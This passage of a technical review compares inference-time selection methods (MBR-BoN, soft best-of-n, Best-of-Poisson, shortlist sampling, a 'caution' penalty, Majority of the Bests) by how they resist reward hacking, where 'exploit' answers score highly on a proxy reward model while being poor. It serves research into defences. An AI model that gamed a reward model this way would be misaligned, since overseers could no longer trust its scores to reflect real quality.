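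Eikema and colleagues tested three remedies. A utility cut-off sets similarities below a threshold to zero. Clustering groups the answers and applies MBR decoding within the largest group. Structure embeddings multiply each similarity by a second similarity, computed with an embedding model fine-tuned to recognize kinds of answer. The table shows how much each remedy increased how often the chosen answer was the most central of its kind, with BERTScore as the similarity measure. It also shows win rates on two sets of ordinary instructions, against OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and against GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

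| Method | Gain in most-central choices | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, both turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR decoding | – | 96.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| Utility cut-off | 11.7 points | 96.1% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Clustering | 37.3 points | 97.0% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| Structure embeddings | 38.7 points | 96.1% | 78.8% | 74.4% |

The remedies clearly work on the constructed pools, but the evidence from ordinary instructions is weak. The largest gain amounts to only 11 of the 80 prompts in MT-Bench, and the cut-off that produced it did worse than plain MBR decoding on the other two tests. The judge was Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model, and its finding that a 13-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o on 90% of prompts is doubtful. Eikema and colleagues also found no clear sign that the remedies helped more on prompts with more varied answers.

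None of the three remedies is meant to protect the less common kind of answer. In the weekend example, clustering excludes hikes completely. A cut-off at 0.7 eliminates the compromise, but in a large pool it also widens the museum answers' lead over hikes from 0.10 to 0.16. A rule could preserve the original split by picking a cluster at random, with probability equal to its share of the pool, and then applying MBR-BoN within it. But if exploits made up 20% of the pool and formed their own cluster, this rule would return an exploit 20% of the time. Without other information about quality, a rule that gives valid but uncommon answers their full share must do the same for exploits.

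### Combining answers or returning several

Some diversity is lost because the method must choose one existing text. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) instead converts the sampled answers into a simpler form, such as a set of items, and computes the best combined answer in that form. If the question is which ocean borders the United States, each sampled answer becomes a set containing the Pacific, the Atlantic or both. If the loss function counts wrongly included and wrongly omitted items, the best set contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples.

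This allows an answer that no single sample gave, but it can still drop valid answers that only a minority of samples give. If 60% of the samples name only the Pacific and 40% name both oceans, the combined answer omits the Atlantic. A probability distribution can keep both the majority and minority answers. Tomov and colleagues show that if each sample is a set of probabilities and the loss is KL divergence, the best answer is their average, so samples split 60 to 40 between two outcomes would produce a forecast of 60% and 40%. Averaging suits weather forecasts, but there is no obvious way to average two essays.

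With cosine similarity, the best combined answer is the direction of the pool's average embedding ē, and its expected loss is 1 minus the length of ē. The loss is about 0.11 in a large pool where all similarities are 0.8, and 0.25 in the weekend example. A system could offer the user more than one answer when the loss is high. However, a large pool with only one kind of answer and similarities of 0.56 throughout would also have a loss of about 0.25.

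Returning several answers is the older approach. Shortly before MBR-BoN appeared, an overlapping group proposed two ways of doing this (Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*). Simply taking the k answers with the highest mean similarity tends to give near-duplicates. Diverse MBR therefore picks the set H of k answers that maximizes

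$$\sum_{h\in H}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in Y}U(h,y)\right)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{h\in H}\;\sum_{h'\in H,\,h'\ne h}U(h,h').$$

The first part rewards similarity to the pool, and the second penalizes similarity among the chosen answers. In the pool of six museum answers and four hikes, a pair of museum answers scores 1.24 − 0.8λ and a pair with one of each scores 1.14 − 0.3λ, so diverse MBR includes a hike when λ is above 0.2. The other method, k-medoids MBR, picks k answers so that every member of the pool is close to at least one of them. With k = 1 it is ordinary MBR decoding.

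Jinnai and colleagues tested both methods on translation, image captions, question writing, sentence writing and summarization, with up to 1,000 inputs per dataset and sets of 4, 8 or 12 outputs. They measured variety by the share of distinct word pairs, by phrase overlap between outputs and, on some tasks, by embedding similarity. In German-to-English and Russian-to-English translation, at the same average quality, diverse MBR gave more varied sets than random sampling or a version of beam search designed for variety. Raising λ kept increasing variety, while the variety from beam search reached a limit.

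The best output in each set was closer to the correct translation under both methods than when the set contained the top answers by mean similarity, so the most typical answers were not always the best ones, even in translation. However, the evaluation picked the best output by comparing it with a known correct translation. In practice, a user or a reward model would have to pick it, and a reward model could again score an exploit highest. The study relied on automatic metrics and left open-ended requests to future work.

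### Consensus as a training objective

MBR-BoN leaves the reference model unchanged, so anyone who wants variety can still sample from it directly. This is no longer true if developers train the model itself to produce typical answers. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They used each answer's mean similarity to its group as the reward, aiming to get the benefits of MBR decoding from a single sample.

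The training often improved scores on automatic metrics. Averaged over three language pairs and two models, the COMET score for translation was 0.616 before training, 0.711 with MBR decoding and 0.719 after training. A variant that doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation reached 0.748. On news summaries, the trained Llama model scored 0.410 on a version of ROUGE-L, compared with 0.365 for MBR decoding.

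Training very probably made the outputs less varied, but Ichihara and colleagues didn't measure variety directly. They sampled several translations for each of 32 English sentences at successive stages of training, and scored them against the correct Japanese translation. The spread of the scores shrank substantially, mostly in the first half of training, while the average rose. The samples also became more similar to the best translations from earlier stages. On 16 news articles, the spread of summary scores fell only modestly, and Ichihara and colleagues suggest that outputs converge less on open-ended tasks. The spread of scores doesn't always reflect variety, since two very different summaries can have the same score and two similar ones can differ in accuracy.

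The objective rewards a loss of variety. In the weekend example, museum answers start with higher mean similarity, so training makes them more common. The next group then contains more of them, which widens the gap in mean similarity. As their share rises from 60% to 100%, the average similarity between two samples rises from 0.56 to 0.80, so the reward is highest when no answers suggest hikes. Ichihara and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the objective had no term to counter this. Fine-tuning on MBR-BoN's choices, as in the DPO experiment, could have a similar but weaker effect, because the reward model also influences those choices and the pairs come from a fixed set of samples.

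### Temperature and the make-up of the pool

Choosing by similarity can't remove much variety from a pool of answers that has little to begin with. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 120 open-ended prompts and grouped them by meaning. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the largest group contained a median of 97% of the answers, compared with 38% for the base model, which had no instruction tuning. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", the instruct model gave 64 answers with the same framing, and nearly all fell into one group.

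The benefit is also small in such pools. Across three small models, returning the central answer of the largest group raised scores on open-ended prompts by at most 0.30 on a ten-point scale. In mathematics, where the sampled answers varied more, voting within the largest group raised Qwen's accuracy from 59% to 67.5% on a larger set of 200 problems. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that where answers do differ, the method is expected to suppress minority views without the user being told. They also note that embeddings of full answers can group texts that share a layout but differ in content, so the 97% may overstate how uniform the advice was.

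Output format also affects diversity. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) finds that models give less varied answers when they must reply in a structured format for software than when they write prose. This is harmless when only one value is correct, but in recommendations, surveys and brainstorming it reduces variety before any selection takes place.

Raising the sampling temperature makes less probable tokens more common. If the first token of an answer determines whether it suggests a museum or a hike, a temperature of 2 changes the 60:40 split to 55:45 and halves the museum answers' lead in similarity. A temperature of 0.5 changes it to 69:31 and almost doubles the lead. But higher temperatures produce worse answers. In Ahmed and Elafifi's experiments, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the quality of single answers by 0.81 points, and choosing by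 similarity recovered only about 0.17, which could be due to chance.

Methods that cut off improbable tokens reduce diversity. In the tests of diverse MBR, stricter cut-offs gave higher average quality but less varied sets than unrestricted sampling. The MBR-BoN experiments used one such method, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 90%. If 92% of answers would begin with a token that leads to a museum, this setting removes hikes from the pool, so neither best-of-n nor MBR-BoN can return one at any β.

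## Similarity compared with other fixes for best-of-n

MBR-BoN lowers the scores of answers far from the centre of the pool. Other fixes use different warning signs: an extreme score, an answer unlike the reward model's training data, or disagreement among the high-scoring answers.

How these fixes compare with MBR-BoN is largely unknown. Khalaf and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and a 2026 study of robot control all left MBR-BoN and MBR decoding out of their main experiments. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Sriraman and Block, is purely theoretical. Yu and colleagues dismiss MBR-BoN as impractical because its computation grows with the square of n, but the dot-product shortcut for cosine similarity avoids this problem. The papers also use different tasks, models and measures of success, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

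### Relying less on the top score

The highest score in a pool is the most likely to be inflated. Khalaf and colleagues hedge against this with soft best-of-n, a rule from earlier work by some of the same authors. It draws an answer from the pool with probability proportional to exp(λR(x, y)), so λ = 0 gives a uniformly random draw and a very large λ gives best-of-n.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes the pool size random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n on that many answers. Averaging the rank density of best-of-n, nu^(n−1), over the random n gives

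$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

This is very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence from the reference model. For uniformly distributed rewards, the divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum for the same expected reward. But this trade-off uses the proxy reward, so μ still has to be small enough to avoid reward hacking.

To choose n, λ or μ, Khalaf and colleagues use an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a calibration set of answers with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and finds the setting at which expected gold reward stops rising. For best-of-n this means solving

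$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du=0,$$

where g(u) is again the average true quality at rank u. In the opening example, with one exploit in a hundred answers, the solution is n = 9.5. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that proxy rank and gold reward have zero covariance among the answers the rule returns. The calibration set must include enough top-ranked answers, because a random sample of 1,000 has only about ten in the top 1%, where a large n makes most of its choices.

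Khalaf and colleagues constructed a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, making true reward fall as proxy reward rose among the highest-scoring answers. Even when only the top 5% of answers were reversed in this way, soft best-of-n with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once pools reached about 50 answers. They also trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a gold reward model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With a suitable λ, soft best-of-n reached the peak gold reward and avoided the later decline. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best λ was 0.

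With a large pool, soft best-of-n draws answers from almost the same distribution as ideal fine-tuning with a KL weight of 1/λ. As in the earlier fine-tuning example, exploits therefore rise at λ = 5 from 1% of the reference model's answers to 60% of those returned.

### Soft selection on robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot. The control model proposes up to 75 short movement sequences, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each. The robot then carries out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the predictions, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each.

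On average, these errors reduced the benefit of extra candidates but did not reverse it. Going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of attempts completed without a safety violation from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the predictions were accurate. In some groups of tasks, however, results got worse with more candidates. In one group involving people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, though Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results.

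The table shows safe completion with 75 candidates. For soft selection, it gives the result at the most favourable λ highlighted for each error.

| Error in the predictions | Highest score | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Khattar and colleagues call this "a modest mitigation", but even that may overstate the effect. They compared several values of λ on the same tasks for which they report results, and with 600 attempts per figure, the standard error of a difference is nearly 3 percentage points. The 53.0% is also higher than the 49.8% for picking the top score with accurate predictions. That could be due to chance, or the score may be a poor guide to finishing a task because it covers only the next five control steps. Reweighting safety and progress, as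 in SLOP, was no more reliable. On held-out test tasks, it raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong, but lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm was too weak.

Soft selection also can't identify movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. Khattar and colleagues examined a stricter rule that considers only candidates with no predicted violation and picks the one with the most progress. Under position noise, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. They point out that no rule based only on the simulator's predictions could filter out these movements.

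A similarity term would add information from outside the simulator, but that information might not help. When the predictions contain random noise, an overrated movement can look like any other. If half the candidates pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the most central candidate may be the one closest to hitting it.

### A random choice from a shortlist

Sriraman and Block propose an even simpler rule, which ranks the pool by proxy reward, keeps the top n/M answers (rounded up) and returns one of them at random. For n = 128 and M = 7, the shortlist has 19 answers. The rule never makes an answer more than M times as likely as it is under the reference model. If 1% of the reference model's answers are exploits and M = 7, the rule returns an exploit at most 7% of the time, however large the pool, compared with 72% for best-of-128 in the opening example.

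Sriraman and Block measure success by how often the returned answer beats a random answer from the reference model, not by how often it beats best-of-n's choice. They prove that the rule's win rate falls short of any other policy π* by at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+M\,\varepsilon+\frac{1}{n}.$$

The first term is the amount by which π*'s probabilities exceed M times the reference model's, summed over all answers. ε is essentially the chance that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better. Increasing n shrinks the last term and leaves the others unchanged, so it never weakens the guarantee. In the corresponding bound for best-of-n, the error term grows with n.

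The guarantee is informative only for very accurate proxies. On AlpacaFarm, the reward models OASST and Eurus disagree on about 36% of pairs. If Eurus's ranking were the truth, the bound Mε would exceed 1 at M = 3, and it would rule nothing out because a shortfall in win rate can't be larger than 1.

Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. They expect it to remain the dominant method where it doesn't matter if performance degrades as n grows.

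In the opening example, best-of-n peaks at an expected quality of 0.82, and soft selection by rank peaks at about 0.81 in a large pool. Choosing at random from the top seventh does better, with 0.86 for 128 answers and 0.87 in the limit. No other rule based on score order can exceed 0.87 here unless it sometimes favours a lower-scoring answer over a higher-scoring one. Every exploit outscores every ordinary answer, so a rule that never does this must give each exploit at least as much probability as the best ordinary answer. Getting closer to 0.99 requires information other than the scores.

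### Answers unfamiliar to the reward model

Yu and colleagues get a second signal from inside the reward model. Their method, which they call caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations after its first ten layers. The training data are up to 5,000 of the reference model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. The network should predict well for answers like these and badly for unusual ones. If T(x, y) is the vector of activations and P(x, y) the prediction, the method returns the answer with the highest value of

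$$R(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

after standardizing both terms. It resembles MBR-BoN, but a similarity term compares an answer with others to the same prompt, while caution compares it with answers to earlier prompts. Caution could therefore detect that most of a pool is strange, which mean similarity cannot. On the other hand, it could miss a lone wrong answer in the usual style, which mean similarity might catch.

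The table adds caution to the earlier best-of-n results at n = 512 and gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Best-of-n | Reward and caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combination also beat best-of-n when each used its best n, by 82.6% to 79.3%. This comparison is fairer than one at a fixed n, and it suggests that caution does more than undo the harm from oversampling. In Yu and colleagues' figures, accuracy falls 1.5 points from its peak to n = 512, although they describe it as improving steadily with n.

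On the two harder tasks, caution alone worked better than combining it with the reward. Yu and colleagues report results for λ from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (caution alone), so λ must be caution's share of the total weight there, not the multiplier in the formula. Even on GSM8K, the best values, 0.6 to 0.8, give caution 1.5 to 4 times the weight of the reward.

Much of what caution detects seems to be formatting. The prompts specify a format for the final answer. In one of the paper's examples, OASST gave the top rank among 1,000 solutions to a long, wrong one that lacked this format, and caution moved it to 996th. A correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems most answers contain the right number but some break the format, and that caution filters these out. A simple format check might have produced part of the gain.

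The choice of activations as the prediction target matters, since accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when the network predicted the output of a randomly initialized network instead. Halving the predictor's error, from about 0.25 to 0.13, lowered final accuracy from 81–82% to 78–80%, probably because the more accurate predictor also predicted unusual answers well.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model where the reward is linear and the proxy errs only in directions that the predictor's training data never cover. In practice, they train the predictor on the reference model's own answers. If that model often produces an exploit, the exploit is in the training data and looks familiar. Caution therefore has the same weakness as MBR-BoN against common exploits.

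They also compared caution with soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and a method that limits the χ² divergence from the reference model, another measure of how far the output distribution has moved. On GSM8K, caution was the most stable as n grew. Adding it to any of the other three gave about the same stability as caution alone.

### Agreement among winners

*Majority of the Bests* (2025) combines the reward model with a vote. It repeatedly draws a smaller set of m answers at random from the pool, finds the highest-scoring answer in each set, and returns the final answer that wins most often. Resampling with replacement isn't strictly necessary, because the k-th highest-scoring answer in a pool of n wins with probability

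$$\left(\frac{n-k+1}{n}\right)^{m}-\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{m},$$

and one can add up these probabilities for each final answer. With n = 100 and m = 10, the top-scoring answer wins only 9.6% of the draws. An isolated exploit therefore loses to a correct result that several other high-scoring solutions share. If m were as large as n, the top answer would win about 63% of the draws and the rule would return the same result as best-of-n.

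Like ordinary majority voting, this method is a form of MBR decoding, but it counts only the solutions selected in small best-of-m draws instead of the whole pool. This helps when the correct answer is in the minority. If 40% of solutions are correct and the reward model scores them higher than the wrong ones, 87% of best-of-4 draws select a correct solution, whereas a plain majority vote usually fails.

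Recurring exploits benefit in the same way. If all exploits share one final answer and outscore everything else, they win more than half of the draws at m = 10 once they make up 6.7% of the pool. If the ordinary solutions also agreed with one another, MBR decoding on the whole pool would tolerate exploits making up almost 50% of it.

### Requirements and very large pools

None of the methods in the table needs the reference model's probabilities, unlike the log-probability penalty.

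| Method | Requirement beyond proxy rewards | Behaviour in very large pools |
|---|---|---|
| MBR-BoN | Embedding model | A fixed β fails if reward errors have no upper limit |
| Soft best-of-n | None | Settles at a fixed distribution unless extreme scores are too common |
| Best-of-Poisson | None | Same risk as best-of-n if μ grows with the pool |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | None | Never makes an exploit more than M times as likely |
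| Caution | Access to the reward model's activations and a trained predictor | Lost 1.5 to 7.5 points between its peak and n = 512 |
| *Majority of the Bests* | Final answers that can be matched | Settles on the most common winner if m is fixed |

For soft best-of-n, very high scores are too common when the average of exp(λR) over the reference model's answers is infinite. If the average is finite, the rule converges as n grows. The average is always finite for normally distributed scores, but it becomes infinite for exponentially distributed ones once λ reaches 1 divided by their standard deviation. Caution's penalty has no upper limit, so unlike cosine similarity it could in principle offset any scoring error, if the answers with the largest errors are also the least familiar.

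The best values of β, λ, μ and M depend on how reliable the proxy is, so a developer still needs some gold scores to set them. Caution may be easier to tune because it standardizes both terms, but its best weight also differed between GSM8K and the two harder tasks.

### Adding a similarity term

The shortlist rule would be the easiest to combine with similarity. A developer could keep the top n/M answers by proxy reward and return the one with the highest mean similarity to the whole pool. This rule uses only the order of the proxy rewards, so M replaces β and the reward model's scale no longer matters. In the opening example with M = 7, expected quality in a large pool would be 0.93 if similarity excluded the exploits but were otherwise unrelated to quality, which is above the limit of 0.87 for scores alone.

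Similarity should be measured against the whole pool because exploits are more common in the shortlist. At M = 60, exploits that make up 1% of the pool would fill more than half of the shortlist and become its typical answers. The combination would also lose Sriraman and Block's guarantee, which relies on choosing at random from the shortlist.

HedgeTune could help tune MBR-BoN, which behaves almost like best-of-n with a combined score when the pool is large. Running HedgeTune on that score for several values of β would give the best n for each.

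Caution and similarity could also be combined in one formula, since each can catch exploits that the other misses. This would add little computation, but both favour conventional answers, so together they could penalize an excellent but unusual answer twice. A test on Yu and colleagues' GSM8K pools, with known correct answers and n up to 512, could compare MBR-BoN, caution and the combination.
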